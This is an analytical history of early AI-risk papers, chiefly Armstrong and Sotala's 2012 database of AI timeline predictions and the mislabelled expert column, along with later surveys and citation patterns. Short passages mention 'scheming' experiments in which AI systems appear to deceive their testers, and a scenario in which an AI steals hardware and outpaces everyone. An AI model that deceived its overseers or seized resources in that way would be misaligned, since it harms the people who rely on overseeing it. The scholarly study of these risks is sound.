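Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature. When the data went online, Armstrong thanked Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012) for commissioning and paying for it. The collection included arguments that computers could never think, which give no date, and only 95 entries included a prediction of when human-level AI would exist.

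Few of the 95 came in a convenient form, such as a year with a 50 per cent probability. Armstrong went through them and reduced each to a single year by these rules:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year.
- If the entry was a survey, he took the median respondent's answer.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. There were few of these, and about as many of one kind as of the other.

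A phrase like "within thirty years" has to be interpreted before the rules can be applied. A prediction made in 2000 with that phrase gives 2030 if read as a deadline, or 2015, the midpoint, if read as a range that starts immediately. The research group AI Impacts later reused the data, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* (2015) notes that Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though people probably mean much the same by both.

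This affects the main result, because whenever Armstrong read such a phrase as a range, he recorded "within forty years" as a prediction of twenty. The paper does not report how often he did this.

Armstrong encouraged readers to set their rules in advance and then produce their own dates from a copy of the data without his estimates. He also admitted that he was one of the predictors. In 2007 he had predicted AI for 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by.

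### A preference for about twenty years

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. That is a fair inference, since people who knew something about the answer should agree more closely.

They then looked at how far ahead each person had predicted, and found a cluster between 16 and 25 years.

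| Group, as the paper labels it | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-expert | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Both | 95 | 34 (36%) |

One explanation they mention is that predicting a date about twenty years away lets people get credit for working on something that will soon matter, with little risk of being proved wrong before their careers end.

The paper presents "15 to 25 years" as folklore that the data confirmed, but when Armstrong (2012) first analysed the data that August, in *AI timeline predictions*, he set out to test a range of 20 to 30 years. That range did not quite fit, and he noticed that 15 to 25 would. A range chosen because many dates fall in it will always look popular, so the 36 per cent describes the data but is not much of a test. A third of all predictions in a ten-year band is still a lot, though, when the dates run past 2100.

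The comparison between the two groups was weak even before anyone found the error. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ranges from experts being 15 percentage points more likely to choose the popular range to 26 points less likely. A reader of the August post warned that the small differences Armstrong mentioned could be due to chance. Armstrong agreed, and said he had done no formal statistics because, with so little data, they would only give a false sense of certainty.

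Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Most were made before the "AI winter" of the eighties and nineties, when interest in the field collapsed, and their predicted dates clustered at about the same number of years ahead as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictors might be making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

That is possible, but the resemblance shows less than it seems to. If people always predict AI in twenty years, those who say so twenty years before it arrives will be right, and their predictions will look exactly like the failed ones. The resemblance suggests that predictors in 2012 knew little more than their predecessors did. This is a reason to be less certain about the date in both directions, as one reader of the August post insisted, not a reason to expect AI later. The paper concludes that people should greatly increase their uncertainty.

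### Predicting AI in time to be saved

In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT noticed that several colleagues expected people to be able to upload their minds into computers around the time they themselves turned seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, based the Maes-Garreau law on this observation, naming it after her and the writer Joel Garreau. In Armstrong and Sotala's version, people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their lives, just in time to save them.

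Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 17 per cent would have been that close. Sotala had earlier counted 6 out of 37.

A person who hopes to be saved by AI needs it to arrive before they die, but not specifically in the last few years of their life. Sotala had checked this too, in a comment under the August post, assuming that everyone lives to 80. AI came within the predictor's lifetime in 31 predictions and after it in 34, though he could count some of the 34 only because the date was too late for the predictor to see. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 27 after it.

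AI Impacts also tested the idea by correlating people's ages with their predicted waits for AI. If people expected AI to arrive around the time they died, a sixty-year-old would expect it about forty years sooner than a twenty-year-old, and the correlation would be strongly negative. In AI Impacts' version of the data it was −0.017, practically zero. The paper's result on this question has held up better than its others.

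### The misread column

In May 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained what had gone wrong in the paper's analysis of experts. The paper describes a label that marks each prediction as expert or non-expert, but she could not find it in the published spreadsheet. Instead, she found a record of how each person had arrived at the prediction, listed as one of the paper's six methods or as "restatement" or "unclear".

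Sixty-two predictions had the entry "expert authority" and 33 had something else, exactly matching the sizes of the paper's two groups. Sotala suggested that someone must have taken the entry to mean that the predictor was an expert, and both he and Armstrong agreed with Grace that the finding rested on an error. The error goes back to the first analysis, since Armstrong's August post already described the 62 as people with relevant expertise and the other 33 as "journalists, writers and such".

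"Expert authority" describes the basis for a prediction, not the person who made it, so an AI researcher who offered a model went into the non-expert group, and a journalist who passed on a researcher's hunch went into the expert group. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on AI, were classed as non-experts, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were classed as experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec had each made more than one prediction and appear in both groups.

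The LessWrong thread that announced Armstrong and Sotala's paper in November 2012 contained an early hint of a problem. One participant remembered many of the non-experts basing their dates on what experts had said. Another did not remember it that way, and nobody pursued the question for more than three years.

Mixing up two groups makes them look more alike. Suppose 30 per cent of real experts and 50 per cent of non-experts choose the popular range. If a quarter of each group is mislabelled, the analyst will see 35 and 45 per cent, which halves the difference. Grace thought about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group and another thirty were doubtful for other reasons, so a quarter is not an extreme guess.

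The error removes the evidence that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, which leaves the paper's claim that no category of predictor stands out unsupported. It does not affect the wide scatter of the dates, the cluster at about twenty years, the resemblance to failed predictions or the result about lifespans, because none of these uses the column. The theoretical case for distrusting experts on this question is also unaffected, since it came from research on other professions.

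The column also showed, though nobody had been looking for this, that predictions based only on expert authority look much like predictions that come with reasons. Grace did not find this surprising, since several people give reasons on some occasions and not on others. Kurzweil's date, for example, does not change much depending on whether he mentions hardware.

### Four groups instead of two

Grace had hoped to repeat the comparison with properly labelled experts but did not have time. Armstrong instead sent her a rough analysis that divided the predictors into four groups. He gave only percentages, so the table uses the smallest counts that would produce them. These counts also add up to his overall figures.

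| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Implied counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

The total is well below 95 because Armstrong seems to have used AI Impacts' edited version of the data. AI Impacts had removed duplicates, survey results, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, and ended with 65. The changes left the median of Armstrong's dates at 2030.

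Armstrong read the data as showing that AGI researchers are optimistic, much like futurists, that the "others" are pessimistic, and that every group except the others still prefers dates 10 to 25 years away. He called the data "incredibly sparse". Dates in that range came from 7 of 13 AGI researchers and 6 of 22 other AI researchers, but a gap that large would turn up about one time in six even if the two groups had the same habits. The preference is also weak among the other AI researchers. Seventeen of them predicted AI within 75 years. If those predictions were spread evenly, three or four would fall 10 to 25 years away, and Armstrong found six.

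The table also allows a rough version of the comparison intended in the 2012 paper. If both kinds of researcher count as experts, 13 of 35 experts (37 per cent) predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 8 of 23 non-experts (35 per cent). So the original conclusion may have been right on this measure, although the evidence for it was wrong. But the similarity comes from combining groups that made different predictions. In AI Impacts' version, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

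It is unclear which forecasters count as experts. AGI researchers think most about the question, but many of them probably chose the field because they expected success fairly soon. In a 2016 review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Grace names two selection effects that worry her: this one, and the greater likelihood that predictions of human-level AI arriving soon will be published.

### Public statements and Michie's survey

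People who expect AI in fifteen years have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in two hundred, who are also seldom asked. A reader of the August post suggested separating people who had chosen to publish a prediction from people who had answered a survey. Sotala took up the idea in 2013 in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, which Armstrong posted for him.

He used a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie had reported forty years earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the participants were 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, and the poll dates from 1972. Little else is known about its method, including whether Michie ran it himself. Sixty-three people answered the question about when machines would reach the level of an adult human:

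| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The people polled were much less hopeful than those who had published predictions. Sotala treated the poll as one piece of evidence that the field's mainstream is more pessimistic than the experts the public hears from.

It could have been more than that, because the poll was already in the database. Armstrong's rule for surveys reduced the 63 answers to one prediction of fifty years. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the database has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, plus an accidental second copy of Michie's poll taken from another paper. Each of those eleven therefore counted as much as the 63 scientists combined.

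Armstrong wrote in August 2012 that nobody before the 1990s had predicted AI more than fifty years ahead, and suggested that early doubters had called AI impossible instead of naming a distant date. But 26 scientists had said "more than fifty years" in 1972, and the rule had hidden their answers.

Counting Michie's respondents separately would not remove the cluster at twenty years, since 16 of them chose that answer, but the share of predictions in the range around it would fall from 36 per cent to about 32. It would also add about 45 predictions of fifty years or longer, which would make the field's early predictions look much more cautious. The respondents had only five answers to choose from, so some who expected AI in thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

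AI Impacts found some support for early researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. In its version of the data, the six individual predictions from before 1980 were all below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. But all six were public statements, and Michie's respondents, who outnumber them ten to one, gave a median of fifty years.

AI Impacts also compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar people. The survey dates were later in three cases, by 7, 11 and 23 years, within the range of the statements in three, and two years earlier in one. This comparison may understate the selection bias in the public statements, because a statement can give a later date than its author expects. For example, someone who expects AI by 2020 and is asked whether it will exist in 2060 would say yes, and the database would record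 the prediction as 2060.

### The 2014 article and later citations

The article on famous predictions appeared two years before Grace's correction, and it repeats the mistake. In a short section summarising the earlier results, Armstrong and colleagues say there is no evidence that experts' predictions differ from those of non-experts. They support this with new figures that leave out dates beyond 2100 and give a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Both figures come from the same two mislabelled groups, so they are invalid for the same reason as the original comparison. The standard deviation for all predictions, 26 years, does not depend on the labels.

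The five case studies do not use the comparison either. Armstrong and colleagues rightly worry that experts who publish predictions may differ from the mainstream of their fields, but they mention this only in a footnote, where they cite Michie.

Later writers have mostly used the parts of the 2012 paper that remain valid. Open Philanthropy's review took its chart of predictions from Grace and quotes a passage in which she cites the paper for its table of the conditions under which experts do well. General reference works still cite the paper for its finding that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years away, sometimes noting that critics object to how it sorted the experts.

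### Dates that have come due

The median of Armstrong's 95 predicted dates is 2030, so at most 47 of them are before 2030. Fifteen had passed by 2012, so between 15 and 47 have passed by December 2026.

Whether the predictions for recent years failed depends on what "human-level" means. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in December 2025 that "we built AGIs", and his colleague Greg Brockman has said that the company's GPT-6 Astra began the "AGI era". On their view, predictions of the mid-2020s were very accurate. But if human-level AI must do everything a person can do at work, it has not arrived, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. Armstrong and Sotala's criterion, "human-comparable cognitive performance", could support either conclusion, though it didn't need to be more exact in 2012, when no AI came close to meeting it.

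Michie's poll is easier to score. The deadlines have passed for the 37 people who answered fifty years or less, so only the 26 who said it would take longer could still be right. The fifty-year answers meant 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so on a generous reading they may have missed by only a few years.

### What AI researchers expect now

Surveys have largely replaced collections of quotations as evidence of what experts think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest recent one. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues, so it avoided the confusion of 2012 about who was an expert. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

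The table compares this with earlier surveys. Most of the figures come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*. The row for 2012 and 2013 comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports four polls from those years, although the online copy is dated 2025.

| Asked in | Survey | People | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 63 | 2022 | 50 |
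| 2005 | Bainbridge | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| 2009 | AGI-09 conference | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute conference | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | four groups | 2040–2050 | 27 to 38 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys asked different questions of different people, and several of the early ones were very small or drew on conferences attended largely by enthusiasts, so the table shows no clear trend. But it gives little support to the idea that experts always predict human-level AI in twenty years. Of the surveys in the table, only the 2023 one has a median in Armstrong and Sotala's favoured range.

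In 2016 Open Philanthropy judged by eye that the median forecast had been moving about a year later every year. That trend has stopped, and the 2023 median was thirteen years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts by five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. 80,000 Hours considered none of them especially reliable, and thought that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion.

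One result of the 2023 survey is a reason to be cautious about the date of 2047. The researchers asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about the "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second should not come after the first. Yet Grace and colleagues report a median of 2116 for the second, 69 years later. That gap is far larger than the 18 years between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the old database.

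The 2023 answers are also three years old, so the respondents had not seen what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of experts since June 2025. By that November, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it had finished three rounds, on general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. The institute also works with "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title through their accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Because known experts and known non-experts answer the same questions, researchers can compare the two groups' forecasts, which the spreadsheet did not allow.

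Wording is still a problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) reports that the panel gave a 28 per cent chance to a scenario of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. It objects to how the institute framed the question and presented the results. It also cites an earlier survey by the same institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of other unlikely events, the answer was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

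## Who used the papers afterwards

Muehlhauser wanted academic papers to reach clever people who would never have found LessWrong. Citation counts are only a rough measure of whether this worked, since they leave out readers who didn't cite the papers and include people who hardly read them.

### Citation counts

PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed 12 citations of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in February 2025 and seven of Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter that September. These numbers are small, but the archive misses many citations. For example, its list for the chapter leaves out Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which cites the chapter and is in the archive.

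In September 2025, Rankless' *Kaj Sotala*, a profile based on the open database OpenAlex, listed 154 citations for nine of Sotala's papers, or about 17 per paper. That total includes only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. The profile also classifies three of the nine papers under space science and extraterrestrial life, which is a reason not to rely on software to sort citations by subject.

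Altmetric, a service that tracks attention to research, counted 122 readers of Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in May 2024. A "reader" here is anyone who had saved the chapter in Mendeley, a program for organising references, so some may never have opened it.

### Who cites them

The table sorts 18 works that cite at least one of the papers. Seven come from PhilArchive's list for the Muehlhauser and Salamon chapter. Five come from cover sheets that the publisher attached to a 2019 copy of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and a 2021 copy of its *Corrigendum* (2015). Each sheet lists only a few recent citing works. The other six are Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 article, Grace's correction of the predictions paper, and three works discussed below, by Yudkowsky, by Everitt and colleagues, and by Bareis and colleagues. Some of the 18 cite more than one paper,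 so the table contains 21 citations.

| Who cites | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Armstrong and Sotala (2012) | Muehlhauser and Helm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors, the institute and Oxford allies | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Other writers on AI risk | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Philosophy, ethics and political theory | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI research | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
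| Other or unclear | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Some outsiders in the sample used the papers, but the sample is too small and uneven to show what share of the citations came from them. A philosophy archive mainly covers work by philosophers and would miss most machine learning papers, so the nearly empty row for AI research is weak evidence of how much AI researchers used the papers. The same is true for policy, because government reports rarely appear in such indexes.

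Several of the philosophers and political theorists in the first column are opponents. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith wrote a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. John Danaher compared people who warn about AI with sceptical theists, who say that God may allow evil for reasons humans cannot see. The claim that a well-behaved AI may be hiding its real aims is similar, because good behaviour then stops counting as evidence of safety. Danaher's article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, the journal Muehlhauser had told the institute to aim for, but it mainly criticised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

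Of the others, Christian Hugo Hoffmann called for more modesty about strong AI, and Ivana Damnjanović used Neal Asher's science fiction novels to ask what AI would do to democracy. Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reviewed two influential arguments for catastrophic risk in *Philosophy Compass*, a journal of survey articles. A short chapter that states a position in numbered claims is convenient for all these purposes, and also for criticizing it.

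The most recent citing work is also hostile. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They cite Sotala and Yampolskiy's observation that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and give this as a reason to study only peer-reviewed work. They include Armstrong and Sotala's paper in their review and correctly report that it stresses how uncertain AI predictions are. But they also list it among papers that define AI by mental states such as consciousness, which fits poorly because the paper's criterion was cognitive performance comparable to a human's.

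### Yudkowsky's question about growth

In the MIRI technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as a "compact overview" for people waiting for Bostrom's book. He also referred readers to the chapter and to Chalmers for replies to arguments that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, such as those based on Gödel's theorem. He could then go straight to the question, left open by the chapter, of how much an AI gains by using each improvement to make the next.

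Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because some neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to give that *k*, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance, but nobody knows the equivalent number for AI.

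Yudkowsky described three possibilities:

- **Below 1.** Returns shrink so fast that self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose *w* units of work bring a return of only log *w*. Then 1,000 units return about 6.9 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting the 6.9 raises the return by less than 0.01.
- **Slightly above 1.** AI speeds up growth gradually, as part of a world economy that already reinvests its gains. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
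- **Far above 1.** One system improves its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and leaves everyone else behind before anyone has built a new chip factory.

He defended the third but presented the whole question as open, and proposed that each side write down its growth curve so that historical evidence could count against it. He used Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter mainly as background. Because he had co-founded the institute that employed Muehlhauser, his recommendation is weak evidence of whether outsiders valued the chapter.

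### The survey's later life

Sotala and Yampolskiy meant their survey to be both a guide for researchers and an introduction for newcomers. Häggström, an early outside reader, discussed the technical report on his blog in July 2013 and later helped get the survey published in *Physica Scripta*. Muehlhauser had expected in 2011 that journals would bring readers, but Häggström read the survey before it was in a journal.

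The survey was republished in 2017 as two chapters of a Springer book on managing the path to the singularity. Sotala describes the edits as minor in *Academic Papers*, a list on his website, but they did include newer references. The chapter on responses cites Christiano's posts on approval-directed agents and the 2015 open letter on AI research, both of which appeared too late for the journal article. Yampolskiy and Armstrong were two of the book's four editors, so the reprint doesn't show that outsiders took an interest in the survey.

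The clearest use by AI researchers came a year later, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Everitt, Lea and Hutter named Sotala and Yampolskiy's article as the previous extensive survey and set out to provide newer references because the field had grown so much. They published at IJCAI, one of the main general conferences on AI. They had some connection to the earlier work, since Muehlhauser and Salamon had built on a definition of intelligence by Hutter and a co-author, and Everitt and colleagues thanked Sotala for comments.

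Everitt and colleagues organised the subject by problem rather than by type of response. They grouped the technical problems shared by the research agendas that OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and researchers at Berkeley had published by 2018. These problems include value specification, which means getting an AI to work towards the right goals, and corrigibility, which means that an AI cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design.

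They mostly cited different works on the topics the other papers covered. Their sources for the intelligence explosion included Good, Vinge, Hutter and Bostrom, but not Muehlhauser and Salamon. For the date of AGI they used surveys of researchers instead of Armstrong and Sotala's database, and for the difficulty of specifying values they cited Bostrom's book. They did cite a 2017 article by Sotala on how far AI could surpass human experts. So a survey was still worth citing after four years as the last inventory of the field, but better-known or newer works had replaced the other papers as sources for individual arguments.

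### Other ways into the subject

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications and found that research had increased significantly since 2015. By 2015, Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter had been in print for about two years and the predictions paper for longer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its open letter on AI research priorities in January 2015. The timing fits the book and the letter better than the papers. But AI systems were also improving quickly in those years, which would have drawn more people to the subject anyway.

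Unlike a literature review, Bostrom's book could develop an argument at length for general readers, and the letter was short enough for thousands of people to sign. Many leading AI researchers signed it, which showed others in the field that the subject was respectable. The letter's research agenda also covered near-term problems, so a researcher could support it without believing in an intelligence explosion. Everitt and colleagues found it the broadest of the agendas they compared, and the only one that included the social consequences of AGI.

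Accounts of how people joined the field rarely mention review papers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a typical route through an invented computer science student, who reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, finds the online forums and chooses a career accordingly. They say the path is real. Research papers appear only later in the story, when the student already works at a technology company.

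Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism, says that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. It does not name these researchers, so this is second-hand evidence. It says the subject reached established academics through Bostrom's 2003 paper, which contains the paperclip example, and through Stuart Russell, who founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Muehlhauser's own examples in 2012 also suggest Bostrom's influence, since the paper he said had recruited two people was one of Bostrom's.

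Critics of the field also choose other texts to attack. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that no single text unites the AI safety community, so they respond to its central figure, Yudkowsky, and his new book with Soares. They have a stake in the matter, because they wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose work some people say will destroy the world. But by 2025 nobody seems to have been using Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter as a statement of the institute's basic position, though people once gave it to Karnofsky when he asked for one.

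Politicians heard about the subject through even shorter texts. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a one-sentence public statement from 2023 on the "risk of extinction from AI" almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament that year.

The papers may still have recruited some people. People remember the book that changed their mind better than the survey they consulted afterwards, and a paper can have an indirect effect through later authors who used it. But the papers were clearly only one of several channels, and the others reached far more people.

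### A small group citing itself

Some critics think work on AI risk looks like a scholarly literature only because a few friends keep citing each other, and the papers contain plenty of evidence for this. According to MIRI's *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013), its researchers and associates wrote 4 of the Springer volume's 20 chapters. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey then relied on those chapters for some of its premises. Yudkowsky recommended one of the chapters, and two of the group edited the book that reprinted the survey.

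Many of the apparent outsiders are connected too. The survey's cover sheets list five citing works, including one by Yampolskiy, one by James Babcock, who has written with him about confining AI, and one by Alexey Turchin and colleagues. Turchin also co-wrote a 2019 article, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. His 13 co-authors included Sotala, Yampolskiy, Armstrong, Häggström (who had helped get the survey published) and Hanson (who had written the critical commentary on Muehlhauser and Salamon).

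Such citations are harmful because they look like independent support. A physicist may read in *Physica Scripta* that experiments confirm the complexity of human values, see a reference to a Springer volume, and not realise that a colleague of one of the paper's authors wrote the cited chapter. Bareis and colleagues describe a similar effect when authors calculate the probability of a catastrophe. They say the precision makes a guess look objective and gives its author the standing of an expert.

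Ahmed and colleagues argue that the wider community sustains itself through forums, forecasting, research papers and prizes that reinforce one another. Hibbard's design is a small example, since it won a prize from the Singularity Institute and then appeared in a survey that the institute's successor published. Transformer quotes researchers who see the same danger in recent experiments on "scheming", in which AI systems appear to deceive their testers. These researchers point out that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers and already believed very powerful AI was near. They compare this with research on ape language fifty years ago, when researchers who wanted apes to talk read too much into the apes' signs.

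The best reply is that hardly anyone else was writing on the subject in 2012. A survey of responses to AGI risk had to cite the people who had proposed them, and leaving out colleagues would have made the survey worse. Researchers in small new fields often cite their colleagues. The other 16 chapters in the Springer volume came from outside MIRI, and one called belief in the singularity a matter of faith. Five of the seven works on PhilArchive's list also came from outside the authors' circle.

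The critics' evidence also has gaps. Bareis and colleagues looked only at papers in two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found few critical voices. They admit that the critics seem to publish elsewhere, so the one-sidedness they found may partly reflect where they looked. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the AI safety work that the article criticises, though any resulting bias should be towards leniency.

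AI safety is no longer a small field, but its researchers still write mostly with one another. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines co-authorship in more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and finds the same pattern in both fields. The analysis excludes people with only one paper in the collection, who make up nearly four-fifths of roughly 20,000 authors, so it describes the regular contributors. Co-authorship also does not show who reads whose work.

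The papers' insularity was a weakness, though it doesn't make their arguments false. Citations from within the group don't strengthen the arguments, so a reader has to check the original evidence. Without such checks, a misread column in the predictions paper went unnoticed for more than three years, until Grace, who also worked on AI risk, went back to the data.

She could do so because Armstrong had put the spreadsheet online. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes requiring researchers to share their data, along with other checks, so that outsiders can test a close-knit group's claims. Sharing data would help with papers like Armstrong and Sotala's, but less with Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, which has no dataset and whose critics have to dispute its argument.

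## Which ideas were new and which were borrowed

Most of the claims in these papers had appeared before, but the papers contain a fair amount of other new work, such as new names or definitions for old claims, new arrangements of known material, new evidence, and assessments of other people's proposals.

The table gives the earliest source found for each main idea. Many of these ideas also circulated in conversation and on mailing lists, so some are probably older than the sources listed.

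| Component | Used by | Earliest source found | What the users added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Good, 1965 (in fiction, Campbell, 1932) | New arrangement |
| Copying as an advantage of machines | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Solomonoff, 1985 | New arrangement |
| Convergent instrumental goals | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Omohundro, 2007; Bostrom, 2012 | Summary only |
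| Intelligence as efficient optimisation | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Summary only |
| Differential intellectual progress | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Bostrom, 2002 | New name for a wider claim |
| Complexity of value | Muehlhauser and Helm | Yudkowsky, in the Sequences | New arrangement of evidence from other fields |
| Moral theories in the hands of a literal genie | Muehlhauser and Helm | Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump | New assessment |
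| Database of predicted dates | Armstrong and Sotala | Wang and Potter's collection, 2012 | New evidence |
| Counterfactual resiliency check | Armstrong and Sotala | Armstrong's post of August 2012 | New name and definition |
| Score for Kurzweil's predictions | Armstrong and colleagues | Their own volunteers | New evidence |
| Weak and strong versions of the AI drives thesis | Armstrong and colleagues | Their 2014 article | New assessment |
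| External and internal constraints | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Chalmers, 2010 | New arrangement, with societal responses added |
| AI confinement | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Drexler, 1986 | New assessment |
| Safe questions and review boards | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Yampolskiy's earlier papers | New assessment |
| Verdicts on each type of response | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Their survey | New assessment |

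### Origins and routes

Writers usually credit Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, but in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution", humans fight off aliens by designing systems that design ever smarter systems. Chalmers thinks this story, among the science fiction he considers, perhaps comes closest to a true intelligence explosion. Good still deserves the credit for setting the idea out as an argument.

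Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Solomonoff also discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial AI researchers, which is close to what Muehlhauser and Salamon later said about copying. But Chalmers recalled in his 2012 reply that he first came across the combined speed and intelligence explosion in 1997, on Yudkowsky's website. A list of earliest sources would not include Yudkowsky for this idea, although without his website Chalmers might have met it later or not at all.

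### New names

Differential intellectual progress is the papers' best candidate for a new idea about what people should do. Muehlhauser and Salamon widened Bostrom's 2002 advice to cover knowledge as well as technology. Bostrom's version gives no reason to hurry a result in decision theory, for example, because such a result is not a technology.

Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the new definition in full and present Bostrom's version as the special case that concerns technology, although Bostrom's came first. They also doubt that anyone knows how to apply either version. Better communication networks, for example, might make AGIs more dangerous by giving them more machines to use, or might make the networks harder to attack. Yudkowsky thought AGI development was dangerous until people knew which designs were safe, while Goertzel and Pitt thought people should invest in it early, when the tools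 were still primitive enough to keep progress slow. Both sides could claim to follow the principle, so renaming it did little to settle what to fund.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also narrowed the term "Friendly AI," which Yudkowsky had defined in 2001 as getting advanced AI systems to act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. They call that general aim "safe AGI" and keep "friendly AI" for Yudkowsky's own approach, as some of Goertzel's papers had already done. This makes Friendly AI one proposal among many for safe AGI, rather than a term for all work on it.

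### Where the survey's scheme came from

Sotala and Yampolskiy almost certainly took the division between external and internal constraints from Chalmers. He had used the same terms four years earlier, and they cite his article several times when discussing confinement, though not for the division itself.

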